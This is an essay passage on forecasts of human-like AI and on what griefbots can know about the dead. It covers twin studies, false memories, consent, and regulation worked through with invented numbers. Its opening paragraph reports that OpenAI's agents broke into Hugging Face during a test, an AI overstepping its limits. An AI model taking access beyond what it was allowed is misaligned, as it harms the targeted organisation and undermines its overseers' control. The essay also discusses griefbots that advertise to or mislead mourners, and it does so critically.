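Companies and governments can also slow the trend on purpose. OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning work in 2026 after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Amodei then called on all the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

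So far this has had little visible effect on the pace of releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. A temporary halt would delay the trend by about its own length, so a full year without training would move the date from 2028 to 2029. Only a lasting restriction, enforced in every country that could train such models, would push the date into the second half of the century. The fifty-year view of 2021 was about technical difficulty, so a delay caused by such a restriction would not show that it was right.

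### What to look for by 2028

Another two years of rising horizons on software tasks would be weaker evidence than it seems that AI can progress to human-like understanding without new ideas. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach about 4,300 hours by the end of 2028 with a four-month doubling time, or about 580 with a seven-month doubling time. Someone who thinks AI still needs a discovery could accept either figure and say that the discovery is needed for everything other than software tasks.

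Results on work that computers can't mark would separate the models better. These would favour the trend:

- METR's staff find AI-designed evaluations useful, and models match people at judging arguments.
- Agents succeed on at least 80% of a fixed set of day-long tasks from real workplaces.
- An AI system gets steadily better at one job over a year, without losing its other skills.
- Models match ordinary adults on fresh personal problems at the first attempt.

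The missing-discovery model would gain support if scores on checkable tasks kept climbing while these results barely moved, especially if developers had spent heavily on them. A general slowdown would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a pause or a shortage of chips. Two years without a discovery would be weak evidence, because the probability of that is 97% if the yearly chance of a discovery is 1.4%, and still 86% if the yearly chance is 7%.

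Clear results could change forecasts a lot. Suppose the forecaster who gives the trend a weight of 40% sees evidence by the end of 2028 that is four times as likely under one model as under the other. If the evidence favours the trend, her weight on it rises to 73% and her median moves to about 2030. If it favours a missing discovery, her weight on the trend falls to 14% and her median moves to about 2067.

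## What a griefbot can know about one person

If the most hopeful forecasts come true, a developer will release a model in 2028 that deals with new situations as sensibly as any adult. Running on that model, the daughter's griefbot would give a thoughtful, well-informed reply when she asks whether she did right to stay away from her grandmother. She still couldn't tell whether her father would have given the same reply, because he died before the lockdown and the new model would have only the same fifteen years of his e-mails to draw on.

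### The best possible guess

Even a program that reasons perfectly has only the evidence in front of it. Suppose that after reading every e-mail, such a program narrows the father's answer to three possibilities:

- He would have told his daughter that she did right (45%).
- He would have told her that she should have gone anyway (30%).
- He would have refused to judge (25%).

If R is the record he left and a is a possible answer, the program's best guess is right with a probability of

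max over a of P(a | R)

which here is 45%. Extra intelligence can't raise this figure, because the percentages already take account of everything the e-mails reveal. A weaker program will do worse, perhaps because it overlooks an e-mail or misreads a joke. General competence therefore brings a griefbot closer to a ceiling, but the record determines how high the ceiling is.

New evidence can change the ceiling. Suppose the daughter finds a letter from 1998 in which her father regrets having obeyed a hospital's visiting rules on the night his own father died. Assume that a man who would have told her to go anyway is four times as likely to have written it as a man who would have given either of the other answers. The three chances then become about 24%, 63% and 13%. The best guess is now that he would have told her to go anyway, and it is much more likely to be right than the previous best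 guess was.

A griefbot that gives only its best guess in the father's voice hides how uncertain that guess is. Before the daughter found the letter, it would have told her that she did right, without indicating that this answer was more likely wrong than right.

A griefbot can be much more accurate about the holiday in Wales. The e-mails describe it, so a competent program can get the main facts right, and anyone can check them against the e-mails. Follow-up questions, such as whether her father had secretly wanted to go to France, are harder. When the daughter asks about the colleague who takes credit for her work, fifteen years of e-mails probably include some of her father's own quarrels at the office, which would narrow the range of likely answers. It also matters less here whether the answer is faithful to him, since good advice would help her whoever it came from.

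She can't check the answer about her grandmother with anyone. Her father's friends and relatives can also only guess what he would have said, and they may disagree.

There may be no definite answer. People often work out what they think while they are talking, and her father might have replied differently if she had been in tears than if she had raised the matter calmly over lunch. It is also unclear whether the griefbot should imitate the man who died in 2019 or the man he would have become by 2026, who would have lost his mother during the lockdown.

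Justin Harrison, who runs the griefbot company You, Only Virtual, argues that a simulation isn't authentic if it can't keep up with the times. In *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?*, Muldoon questions whether current technology can estimate how someone's personality would have developed. His doubt is reasonable, because a program simulating a dead father would have to guess how he would have changed and then what the changed man would say. If each guess has a 70% chance of being right, the program gets both right about half the time.

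### Tests on living people

Researchers can measure fidelity by imitating living people and comparing the imitation's answers with theirs. The best-known attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

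The commonly quoted figure of 85% is a ratio. The simulations matched about 69% of people's answers, while the people matched about 81% of their own answers after two weeks, and 69 divided by 81 is about 0.85. This adjustment is fair, since a program can hardly be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. But a reader who hears "85% accurate" may not realise that the average simulation got nearly a third of the answers wrong. Accuracy also varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so for roughly two-thirds of the participants the simulation matched between 63% and 75% of their answers.

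Much of a simulation's apparent knowledge of an individual is knowledge of similar people. Park's team also built simulations using only basic facts about a person, such as age, sex, race and political leaning. These scored 71% on the same adjusted scale, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

If 80% of fathers would give the same answer to a question, a program that attributes that answer to every father is right 80% of the time without using any information about the individual. To test whether a program can tell people apart, researchers therefore also look at the correlation between its answers and the people's own answers. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall from person to person exactly in line with each other, and 0 if there is no such relationship.

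Larger studies of "digital twins", as simulations of living people are usually called, have reported both measures. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Olivier Toubia and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans answer about 500 questions over four sessions. The result was close to Park's. Twins built from these answers matched about 72% of the answers the researchers had held back, while people matched about 82% of their own answers when asked the same questions again.

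Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then gave the twins a much harder test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They ran 19 new studies on panel members and their twins, and compared the two on 164 outcomes. The correlation averaged only about 0.2, which means that differences between the twins accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences between the people. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve predictions of the exact answer a person would choose.

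The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. This is a serious problem for griefbots, because the daughter misses her father partly for the ways he was unlike other fathers. If he had held an unusual view of the lockdown, a program that tends to give typical answers would be especially likely to get it wrong.

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may get more out of the same data. But a griefbot's task is harder than a twin's in other respects. The twins mostly had to choose from a few fixed answers, while a griefbot has to write its own. Living participants can sit for an interview designed to bring out their values, but the father's e-mails were about whatever he was dealing with that day. Guo and Metaxas's experiment with one volunteer's private messages came closer to a griefbot's conditions, and none of the imitations was convincing.

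A better test would be to build a griefbot from a living father's e-mails up to 2019 and ask it about things that happened to his family afterwards. The father and his daughter would answer the same questions separately, with the daughter guessing what he would say. If griefbots predicted the fathers' answers better than the daughters did, over many questions and many families, a daughter would have some reason to trust a griefbot's view of her father over her own. No published study appears to have done this.

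### What the record leaves out

The size of a record is a poor guide to how much of a person it covers. The head of a Chicago marketing company gave Anthropic's Claude 17,500 pages that his late father had left in five binders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ένας νεκρός πατέρας, «ζωντάνεψε» με την ΤΝ*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. Nineteen people spent six months and $150,000 building RichieBot from these pages, partly to show clients what the company could do. They added a hologram-like image and a voice modelled on saved voicemail messages.

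The father had worked in advertising and entertainment, and the binders held his work documents, including notes on clients and an unfinished book. They could be used to answer many questions about his career but probably very few about his mother. At a technology event in July, RichieBot told visitors when it didn't know the answer to a question. That is the right reply when the answer isn't in the record, although it may disappoint someone who came to talk to her father.

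Sherry Turkle, who writes about people's relationships with technology, tried to simulate her mother with a griefbot. Her mother had died in 1968, when Turkle was 18, and left no digital record. Arab48's *من الصور التذكارية إلى روبوتات الموتى* (2026) summarises Turkle's account of the attempt in *The Washington Post*. Staff at one griefbot service suggested inventing some conversations, so Turkle had an AI program write messages in her mother's name, based on Turkle's own diaries. When she asked the resulting bot, "Are you safe?", it replied with a general offer of companionship and support.

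She then gave the diaries to ChatGPT and told it to speak as her mother. When she asked it the same question, it replied that it was at peace in the afterlife. Turkle also asked why her mother had left her father, and it described loneliness and a failed marriage. But according to the diaries, her mother left after finding out that he had carried out psychological experiments on Turkle when she was a child.

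The program's two replies went wrong for different reasons. No diary could have revealed what happens after death, so no improvement in AI would have made that answer reliable. But the reason for the separation was in the material, and a more capable model might well have found it. Some of today's failures of fidelity are therefore failures of competence, which better models should reduce.

Whoever supplies the record for a griefbot also shapes the person it portrays. You, Only Virtual works from the dead person's conversations with one friend or relative, so it portrays the dead person as they appeared to that friend or relative. Muldoon also describes a Chinese content creator, Roro, whose mother had often followed care with criticism. Roro wrote down the main events of her mother's life for a chatbot, altering parts of the story to make her mother gentler and more attentive. She found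 the process healing, and a gentler mother may have been what she needed, but the chatbot's kindness was not evidence of what her mother had been like.

The father's e-mails could mislead his daughter even if she left none out. If most of them were to her, they show how he wrote to a child he wanted to protect. He may have written differently to his brother about their mother's care. A perfect reasoner would realise this and be less certain of its answer, but it couldn't reconstruct what he wrote to his brother.

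One way around the problem is to record people while they are alive. Tikvah's *I shall go to him but he will never come back* (2026) describes how the company StoryFile filmed Peter Listro, who was 83 and dying of blood cancer. A producer had him say stock phrases for later use, such as "I love you too" and "bye for now". Listro did say these words, though somebody else chose them. An interviewer with more time could ask a dying man about his regrets, his faith or what he thinks children owe their parents. In 2019 nobody would have thought to ask him about a lockdown, but his views on duty would have narrowed down how he might respond to one.

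### What mourners notice

A griefbot can move people while knowing little about the person who died, as a University of Colorado Boulder study by Manning and colleagues shows. Each of the 16 participants filled in a short survey about a dead relative or friend, covering their relationship and the person's character and way of talking. A researcher pasted the details into ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4, checked the replies and typed them into a Zoom chat. Replies took 60 to 90 seconds. Participants talked for about 20 minutes to each of two versions, one that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about that person.

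Most users preferred the version that spoke in the first person, and several addressed the other version as "Grandma" or "Grandpa" anyway. They cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One user was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where the bot had got it from. But almost any affectionate relative might say this to almost anyone, so her reaction is weak evidence that the bot had captured a particular person.

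Participants were far less forgiving about individual words. A bot playing one man's stepfather got the stepfather's background right but called the man "champ", which his stepfather would never have done. The man nearly ended the session, according to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost, what would you want*. Another participant's grandmother used to call her "mija", a Spanish endearment, and the bot added other Spanish phrases that her grandmother would not have used. The participant noticed at once but carried on.

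People can easily tell when a griefbot doesn't sound like the dead person, because they heard that person talk for years. But they can't check its answers from memory when they ask about something they never learned, as participants in the study often did. Its errors about the person's past or opinions can therefore pass unnoticed.

This difference probably grows with use. A user who corrects every wrong word, such as "champ", will eventually have a griefbot that sounds very like her father, but her corrections won't teach it what he thought about subjects he never discussed with her. The familiar voice may also make her more likely to believe what it says. Her satisfaction would be a poor measure of how accurately the griefbot represents him, just as it is a poor measure of whether advice is good.

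A griefbot can also resemble someone by luck. One woman thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother than the first-person one, because her grandmother used to talk at people rather than with them. The researchers hadn't known how her grandmother talked, and the narrator's long descriptions happened to match.

Some mourners would say they want comfort and don't need accuracy. Anthony, a 55-year-old laboratory technician, paid $30 to make a bot of his cousin, who died in October 2024. Rolling Stone's *KI-Chatbots halten Verstorbene am Leben. Aber sollten sie das?* reports that Anthony never quite got the accent right, yet still chats with the bot almost two years later. He says he is only talking to a character. The limits of the record matter fairly little to someone who thinks of the bot this way, but they matter a great deal to the daughter if she wants to know whether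 her father would have forgiven her.

The Boulder results come from a few volunteers willing to try the technology, in single sessions with a researcher screening the replies. All of them said they would use it again, although many worried about its effect on more vulnerable relatives. The results can't show what happens to someone's memories after months of conversation.

### Invented memories

The Fudan University study *Remember You* gives some idea of what longer use does. Li and Lan interviewed 26 people who had all used a simulation for at least a month, and some for two years. One participant, S17, showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The simulation replied that the day had been windy, that her grandmother had told her to wear her scarf, and that S17 had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. S17 didn't remember this. She couldn't decide whether she had forgotten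 it or the program had made it up, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

Other users explained mistakes away, like the man who put his simulated uncle's forgetfulness down to the uncle's age. A woman admitted that she was gradually forgetting her father's stern and stubborn side because she didn't want him to be like that. In such cases the user's memory and the simulation can become more alike without either becoming more accurate.

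One participant's experience was very close to the daughter's. While her grandmother was suffering, she had thought it might be better if the old woman died, and she later felt guilty about it. Talking to the simulation felt to her as if her grandmother were forgiving her. She said she knew it wasn't real but felt better. Her account is good evidence that simulated forgiveness can bring relief, but it gives no evidence about whether her grandmother would have forgiven her.

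Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the scarf problem "mnemonic distortion" in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published on 3 November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out her argument. The distortion happens when false material from a griefbot becomes part of a user's memory of the dead person, so that the user's idea of that person comes partly from the program. In the worst case, the false material replaces what the user remembered.

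Ward accepts that human memory is unreliable even without griefbots. A sister's version of a childhood holiday, for example, can change how someone remembers it. But she thinks griefbots add a particular danger, which she calls boundary conflation. A reply may mix what the dead person wrote, extensions of his known views, and pure invention, all in the same voice. She compares this to reading a biography of a familiar author in which somebody has inserted unmarked false passages. The reader recognises much of the book as true and so believes the rest.

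Ward argues that the danger is worse because people overestimate how accurate language models are, they tend to trust a source that responds to them more than one that doesn't, and grief can impair their thinking. She also argues that people who want only a feeling of closeness are still at risk. Someone who asks a simulation of their father about the day's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, which a photograph could not give them. Ward does not think the harm is inevitable, because much depends on how designers build the product.

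Her comparison with the biography is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often griefbots change people's memories. Li and Lan's interviews can't show this either, because they had no independent record of what happened in the participants' families. The nearest experimental evidence is in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether suggestive questions from an AI interviewer could create false memories in witnesses to a crime. Doug Belshaw's *So far, so dystopian* quotes the results. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of which were misleading. Those who talked to a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. The false memories were just as numerous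 a week later.

The researchers in that experiment intended to mislead people, unlike a griefbot's designers, and the participants had no emotional tie to the events. But the experiment makes it more plausible that a chatbot can change what people remember, and a mourner who talks to a griefbot every evening has far more exposure than someone who answers a few questions about a video.

This makes the holiday in Wales a riskier subject for the daughter than it seemed. She knows that her father never heard of the lockdown, so she can tell that any reply about it is new. But if she asks about the 2011 holiday and the griefbot adds a detail that isn't in the e-mails, such as her father carrying her little brother up the last stretch of a hill, she may accept it. She might not think to check the e-mails, and even if she did, they might not mention the hill.

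### Steinhart's stages

In *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart (2007) imagined how simulations of people might develop over the next fifty years. He divided such a simulation into a diary, which stores everything recorded about a person's life, and an animator, a program that tries to reconstruct the person's character and point of view from the diary. This is much like the division between the record and general competence. He described possible versions for 2016, 2026 and 2056, but said that he wasn't trying to predict the future accurately and that "the precise timing really isn't important". The table therefore compares the order of events rather than their dates.

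| Stage | Diary | Animator | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | From birth, a computer logs purchases, music, photographs and location | Answers factual questions in text, but can't pass a Turing test | Chatbots converse far better than this; phones and companies hold much of the data, but in scattered form |
| 2026 | A wearable device also records speech, keystrokes and vital signs | Has near-human intelligence, speaks in the person's voice and reacts as they would have on a chosen day | Fluent conversation and cloned voices are common; no one has shown that a program reacts as a particular person would |
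| 2056 | Implants record the brain, and software models it for every day of the person's life | Is conscious exactly as the person was | Nothing close |

Steinhart expected rich diaries to come first and good conversation later, but roughly the reverse has happened. The simulation he predicted for 2016 has a lifetime of data and can barely hold a conversation. The Boulder griefbots of 2026 had only a short survey to work from, yet conversed well enough to bring people a sense of closure. Language models became fluent by training on the writing of millions of strangers, a route he didn't foresee and one that needs no data about the person. Today's griefbots can therefore make confident statements about the dead that go well beyond the data they were given.

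Even if companies had followed his timetable, the diaries would still be short. They start at birth, so the first child to have one, in 2016, would be ten now.

Steinhart also proposed a test of fidelity, the personalised Turing test. A close relative, friend or colleague exchanges typed messages with either the real person or the simulation, and the simulation passes if they believe it is the person. The test works only while the person is alive, because afterwards the relative already knows the answer, so it can't be used on the daughter's griefbot. A company could still use it to judge its general method on living customers, provided the testers asked about new situations as well as shared memories.

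Steinhart also saw that a faithful simulation would have to leave out what the person had forgotten. If a visitor chooses to meet a man as he was at 70, the animator should lack most of his childhood memories, even though the diary describes his childhood in detail. By that standard, a faithful answer about the holiday in Wales might be that he couldn't remember much of it. The daughter would have to decide whether she wanted the facts about 2011 or her father's hazy memory of them, since a griefbot can't give both in the same reply. Steinhart suggested a separate program for the facts, which would hold more information about a person than he had himself.

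Steinhart claimed that people can survive death in such simulations, which goes well beyond imitation. *Digital survival with griefbots* (Gan, 2026) proposes a theory that allows for this possibility and treats survival as a matter of degree. If survival depends partly on how closely a simulation reproduces someone's character, a griefbot made from a 100-word description would preserve very little of that person, however clever the model.

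The records people leave behind may now start to become more complete. Jed Brubaker, who worked on the Boulder study, expects most people to have their own AI agents within five years, according to Reporter.gr. The agents would help with everyday tasks and collect a great deal of personal data, and they could become griefbots after their owners die. Someone who dies in 2050 might leave decades of conversations about work, illness, money and family, including many questions he would never have discussed by e-mail. A griefbot made from those conversations could potentially be much more accurate than any that exists today, though it would still have to guess about events after his death.

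The daughter's father died in 2019. Human-level AI may read his e-mails better than present models do and find things in them that she has missed, but it would find the same things whether it arrived in 2028 or 2071. To learn more about him than the e-mails contain, she would have to look for letters or talk to people who knew him, and some of them will not be alive in 2071.

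## How to decide about griefbots while experts disagree

The daughter can't wait until 2071 to decide whether to build a griefbot of her father. The companies that sell griefbots and the governments that regulate them have to act now too. Some of their decisions would be the same whether AI reaches human-like understanding in 2028 or in 2071. To find out which, they can ask whether they would decide differently if they knew for certain that the date was early or that it was late.

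### Decisions that don't depend on the date

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes three hypothetical griefbot services that companies could already build and examines what could go wrong with each.

The first is MaNana, which imitates dead grandmothers. Bianca can't afford the 50-euro monthly fee, so she uses the free version, which puts advertisements in the replies. While she is making carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the bot tells her to order one from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to say a proper goodbye, but MaNana lets users delete only their accounts, not the bots.

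Better AI wouldn't help Bianca, and might make the advertisement harder to notice. Hollanek warns that strong emotional bonds make users especially easy to manipulate, the University of Cambridge reports. He and his co-author want designs that prevent griefbots from being used for advertising. They also want companies to let users retire a bot with dignity, perhaps through a digital funeral, and to retire bots automatically after a long period without use.

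In the second story, eight-year-old Sam talks to a bot that his mother trained before she died. The bot corrects him when he refers to her in the past tense, and later it describes an upcoming meeting in person. A more capable bot might avoid promising the meeting, but it could also make his mother's death harder for Sam to accept. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict griefbots to adults because so little is known about how they affect children. Jack Manning, who ran the Boulder study, lost his sister as a child. In HealthDay's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (2026), he called it "a very scary thought" that ChatGPT could answer him as her, late at night and unsupervised.

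An age limit on specialist services won't protect many children if they can make a griefbot with a general chatbot. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media reported that 72% of about 1,000 American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. AI companions are similar to griefbots, though the survey wasn't about griefbots.

The third story is about Henry, who is dying and secretly makes a bot of himself for his two adult children. His son ignores it and keeps getting reminders, some written by the bot. His daughter finds the daily conversations exhausting and asks the company to switch it off. The company refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years. To prevent this, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose mutual consent, where both the person imitated and the person who will talk to the bot must agree.

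Most people who have died never had a chance to agree to being turned into a griefbot. Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who write on the ethics of digital remains, have proposed a ban on griefbots of relatives and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unworkable, partly because companies can't easily verify a dead person's consent. They suggest that companies prompt users to consider the dead person's wishes, for instance by asking whether the two ever discussed what kind of memorial that person wanted. This may make some users stop and think, but a determined user can click through the prompt.

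Some companies ask relatives instead, but relatives may disagree. The daughter's brother, for example, might hate the idea of a griefbot of their father. Even if the family knew when human-like AI would arrive, they would still have to decide whose wishes should count.

Disclosure is also urgent on either view, as a case from China shows. A woman talked on a video call to an avatar of her son, who had died in a car accident, and believed it was him. Her family had ordered the avatar from the company Super Brain, whose founder described it as a "well-intentioned lie", according to The Straits Times' *China seeks to rein in risks from AI ‘digital humans’*. The company said it always obtains the family's consent, but the woman had not agreed to talk to a simulation, so the call would fail the test of mutual consent.

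### Decisions that do depend on it

Suppose that in 2018 the daughter's father had signed a form allowing his family to make "a chatbot from my e-mails". He would probably have imagined something like Fredbot, which only quoted its subject. In 2026 the form could cover a program that gives new opinions in a copy of his voice, and by 2040 it might cover one that manages the family's savings. Slow progress would keep the form close to his intentions for decades, while fast progress could make it out of date within a few years.

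He could have dealt with this by agreeing to particular uses for a limited time. For example, he might have allowed a text chatbot that talks about family history, doesn't comment on events after his death, and stops in 2030 unless his daughter renews it. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, mention a stricter option: letting the program say only what the person wrote or said. This would make the date of human-like AI almost irrelevant, but the griefbot couldn't answer the daughter's questions about her colleague or her grandmother.

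Long contracts carry a similar risk. A twenty-year subscription bought in 2026 runs until 2046. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, and those surveyed in 2024 gave the same odds for 2042. In that time the company might replace the model ten times, and each new model could change how the simulated father sounds and what the bot will discuss. A yearly contract has little downside if progress is slow, and it lets the user leave if the product becomes something they didn't want. Someone like Henry could still set money aside for his grandchildren, as long as they decide whether to spend it on a bot.

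A company may also be able to learn more from a dead person's data as AI improves. By 2046, a better program might infer from the father's e-mails an illness or an affair that he never mentioned. But if the company deletes the e-mails, the family loses the chance that a later model will find something valuable in them. The safest arrangement is for the daughter to keep the archive and the company to hold a copy only while she uses the service.

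The most serious decision that depends on the date is whether to give a griefbot the power to act. Morris and Brubaker expect that some generative ghosts will be able to take part in the economy and carry out complex tasks with little oversight. Many may start as "generative clones" of living people. A busy professional might use one to answer her less important e-mails in her own style. When she dies, the clone could continue without anyone deciding to create a griefbot.

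Spitale and Germani want griefbots to have as little power to act as possible. On the fifty-year view, such a strict rule would prevent almost no useful work, because agents would keep making expensive mistakes for decades. On the near-term view, it might soon prevent a competent program from helping a widow with her husband's paperwork. But competence doesn't give a program authority. An executor can sell a dead man's house because a will or a court has given her that power, and she has to answer for how she uses it. Even a perfect agent should therefore need a living person's approval before it spends money, signs anything or contacts people in a dead person's name.

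### Companions and living experts

Companion bots, which play an invented friend or partner, don't raise the problem of a dead person's consent or of fidelity to a real person. The rules on advertising, children and ending the service apply to them for the same reasons as to griefbots. The date when AI reaches human-like understanding matters mainly if users ask companion bots for advice. A clumsy companion may do little damage in light conversation, but a user who trusts one with decisions about her health needs it to be reliable.

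An avatar of a living expert is easier to govern because the expert can check it. A bereavement counsellor who licenses a chatbot to answer in her name can read a sample of its replies, correct them, and withdraw the chatbot if it gives bad advice. How many replies she needs to read depends on how reliable the AI is, and therefore on when AI reaches human-like understanding. If she dies, nobody can correct the avatar on her behalf, so her contract should state whether the avatar continues.

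In September 2026 China's top court issued guidelines that bar anyone from using AI to create or distribute a recognisable copy of another person's face or voice without that person's consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). This protects the counsellor from a company that copies her without asking, but it doesn't improve an avatar's advice if she has agreed to be copied.

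### Whether better AI does less harm

Better AI should reduce some harms. A griefbot that understands what the lockdown meant is less likely to blame the daughter for obeying it, and a better model should detect more often that someone is in danger. But people may use a better griefbot more, trust it more and find it harder to give up.

A griefbot with a lower error rate can even do more harm if people use it more. Suppose one reply in a hundred is bad, and a mourner finds the griefbot so awkward that she reads only 20 replies a week. She will see about ten bad replies a year. If its successor gives one bad reply in a thousand, but she enjoys it enough to read 400 a week, she will see about 21 bad replies a year and will probably be less prepared for them.

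Falling costs have a similar effect, because many more people can now afford to find out whether a griefbot helps or harms them. Rolling Stone reports that when Anthony, the laboratory technician, lost his brother in 2016, an AI version of his brother would have cost far too much. Eight years later, he paid $30 for the bot of his cousin.

The best experimental evidence on heavy use comes from general chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less. The researchers assigned participants different voices and topics but didn't control how long they talked. Lonely people may have chosen to talk more, so the result doesn't prove that chatbots made them lonely.

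For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training and instructions increased the models' persuasiveness more than extra size did, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The conversations were short and about politics, but the results make it plausible that a company could make a griefbot more reliable without making it more manipulative, if it trained the model for that purpose.

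There is very little direct evidence about how griefbots affect mourners. Spitale and Germani report that some early users found them cathartic, while critics fear that others will become stuck in mourning. They also cite a 2006 study by Craig Klugman in which nearly 96% of people kept up some bond with the dead, for example through dreams or by talking at a grave. Griefbots may therefore extend something that most people already do, although, unlike a grave, a griefbot replies and can send notifications when the user stays away.

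Clinicians have mostly been cautious. In November 2025 the American Psychological Association warned people not to use chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional, because there was too little evidence that they are safe and effective. The warning was about mental health in general, and the association hadn't tested griefbots. To establish whether griefbots are safe and effective, researchers would need to randomly assign willing mourners to use one or not, and follow both groups for at least a year.

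### Medical device or personal choice

In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (2022), Nora Freya Lindemann argues that governments should regulate griefbots as medical devices. A company would then have to show that its griefbot is safe and helps people before selling it widely. She also worries that a company could undermine a mourner's autonomy by using the dead person's likeness to influence what the mourner buys.

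Her proposal suits a griefbot that claims to treat people whose grief has become an illness. It suits most bereaved people less well, because only about one bereaved adult in ten develops prolonged grief disorder, as estimated in a 2017 meta-analysis by Marie Lundorff and colleagues. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also consider the rule too narrow, because it wouldn't apply to a service such as MaNana, which offers company and entertainment to people who are no longer grieving. They prefer clear warnings about risks, written with the help of psychologists and shown before the first conversation.

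In *The Affective Scaffolding of Grief in the Digital Age* (2024), the philosophers Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano describe griefbots as scaffolds, meaning outside supports that people use to manage their emotions, such as a photograph or a weekly call to a friend. This idea is useful in the daughter's case because a support can help someone recover or can take the place of recovery. The griefbot is probably helping her if she talks to it on her father's birthday and then rings her brother, but probably not if she stops ringing him because the griefbot is easier to talk to. The same product can have either effect, so testing the product alone won't show who should use it.

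This supports letting adults choose. Zhang Xinyu, who talks to an avatar of her father, told AFP that it makes her feel "fully recharged in an instant", although her friends warned that it was a false comfort. According to Muldoon, Anthony and Roro valued their bots too, and Roro wanted hers, a gentler version of her mother, to give other people "the words they needed to hear". A regulator that banned griefbots would take something valuable from all three and would have to explain why it could judge their grief better than they could.

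But the case for choice depends on users being told what they are choosing and being able to stop. It also applies only to the user. Roro's bot was public, so her followers could talk to it too, and her mother had no say in how the bot changed her character or in who could talk to it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would keep griefbots off social media in case relatives come across one unexpectedly.

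Morris and Brubaker list the choices a designer has to make and call for research on their effects, but they don't propose a set of rules. One choice is who makes the griefbot. People who make their own can correct it while they are alive, which solves part of the consent problem. This won't help the daughter, but it could help people who are alive now.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator can let companies sell griefbots freely, allow limited sales with regular reviews, or ban them. Under limited sales, only adults could buy griefbots, contracts would be short, and the griefbots would have no power to act. Let p be the chance that reliable systems arrive within ten years. The invented scores below are the total benefit to mourners minus the harm.

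| Policy | Reliable AI soon | Reliable AI late |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 10 | −8 |
| Limited sale with review | 6 | 2 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Here better AI reduces harm. Free sale does best if reliable griefbots come soon and worst if mourners spend ten years with bad ones. The expected scores are

free sale: 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8

limited sale: 6p + 2(1 − p) = 4p + 2

Limited sale and free sale score the same when 14p = 10, or p ≈ 0.71. Free sale scores higher when p is above that point, and limited sale when it is below. A ban never scores highest, because limited sale always scores at least 2.

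Now suppose that better AI makes griefbots more harmful, because people become more attached to convincing ones, while today's clumsy ones offer a little comfort and are easy to stop using.

| Policy | Reliable AI soon | Reliable AI late |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | −10 | 4 |
| Limited sale with review | −1 | 3 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Free sale now scores 4 − 14p and limited sale scores 3 − 4p. Free sale scores highest if p is below 0.1, limited sale if p is between 0.1 and 0.75, and a ban if p is above 0.75.

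An expert who puts p at 0.2 and one who puts it at 0.7 should both choose limited sale under either set of numbers, so the regulator doesn't need to settle their disagreement before it acts.

At p = 0.9, however, free sale is the best choice in the first table and a ban is the best choice in the second. A regulator who is confident that reliable AI will come soon therefore needs to know whether it will reduce or increase harm. If r is the chance that it reduces harm, limited sale is still the best choice at p = 0.9 for any r between about 10% and 75%. Research on how griefbots affect mourners could be more useful to this regulator than another survey about when reliable AI will arrive.

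Limited sale scores well partly because the scoring is based on reviews that work. Suppose companies ignore the reviews, and limited sale scores −3 instead of 2 when reliable AI comes late. In the first table, a ban would then be best if p is below a third, limited sale if p is between a third and about 0.56, and free sale if p is higher. A regulator without the staff to enforce limited sale shouldn't assume that it is the safe middle option.

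### When waiting is worth it

Limited sale also gives the regulator time to learn. In the first table, limited sale scores 4 when p is 0.5. If a perfect test revealed when reliable AI will come, the regulator would choose free sale half the time, scoring 10, and limited sale the other half, scoring 2. The average would be 6, so the test is worth 2 points more than choosing limited sale without it.

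Real tests are less certain. A test that is right 80% of the time raises the average score by only 0.6, to 4.6. A review is useful only if some possible result would change the decision, so a test that is right 70% of the time adds nothing. Even when it points to an early date, it raises p only to 0.70, just below the 0.71 needed for free sale, so the regulator would keep limited sale whatever the result.

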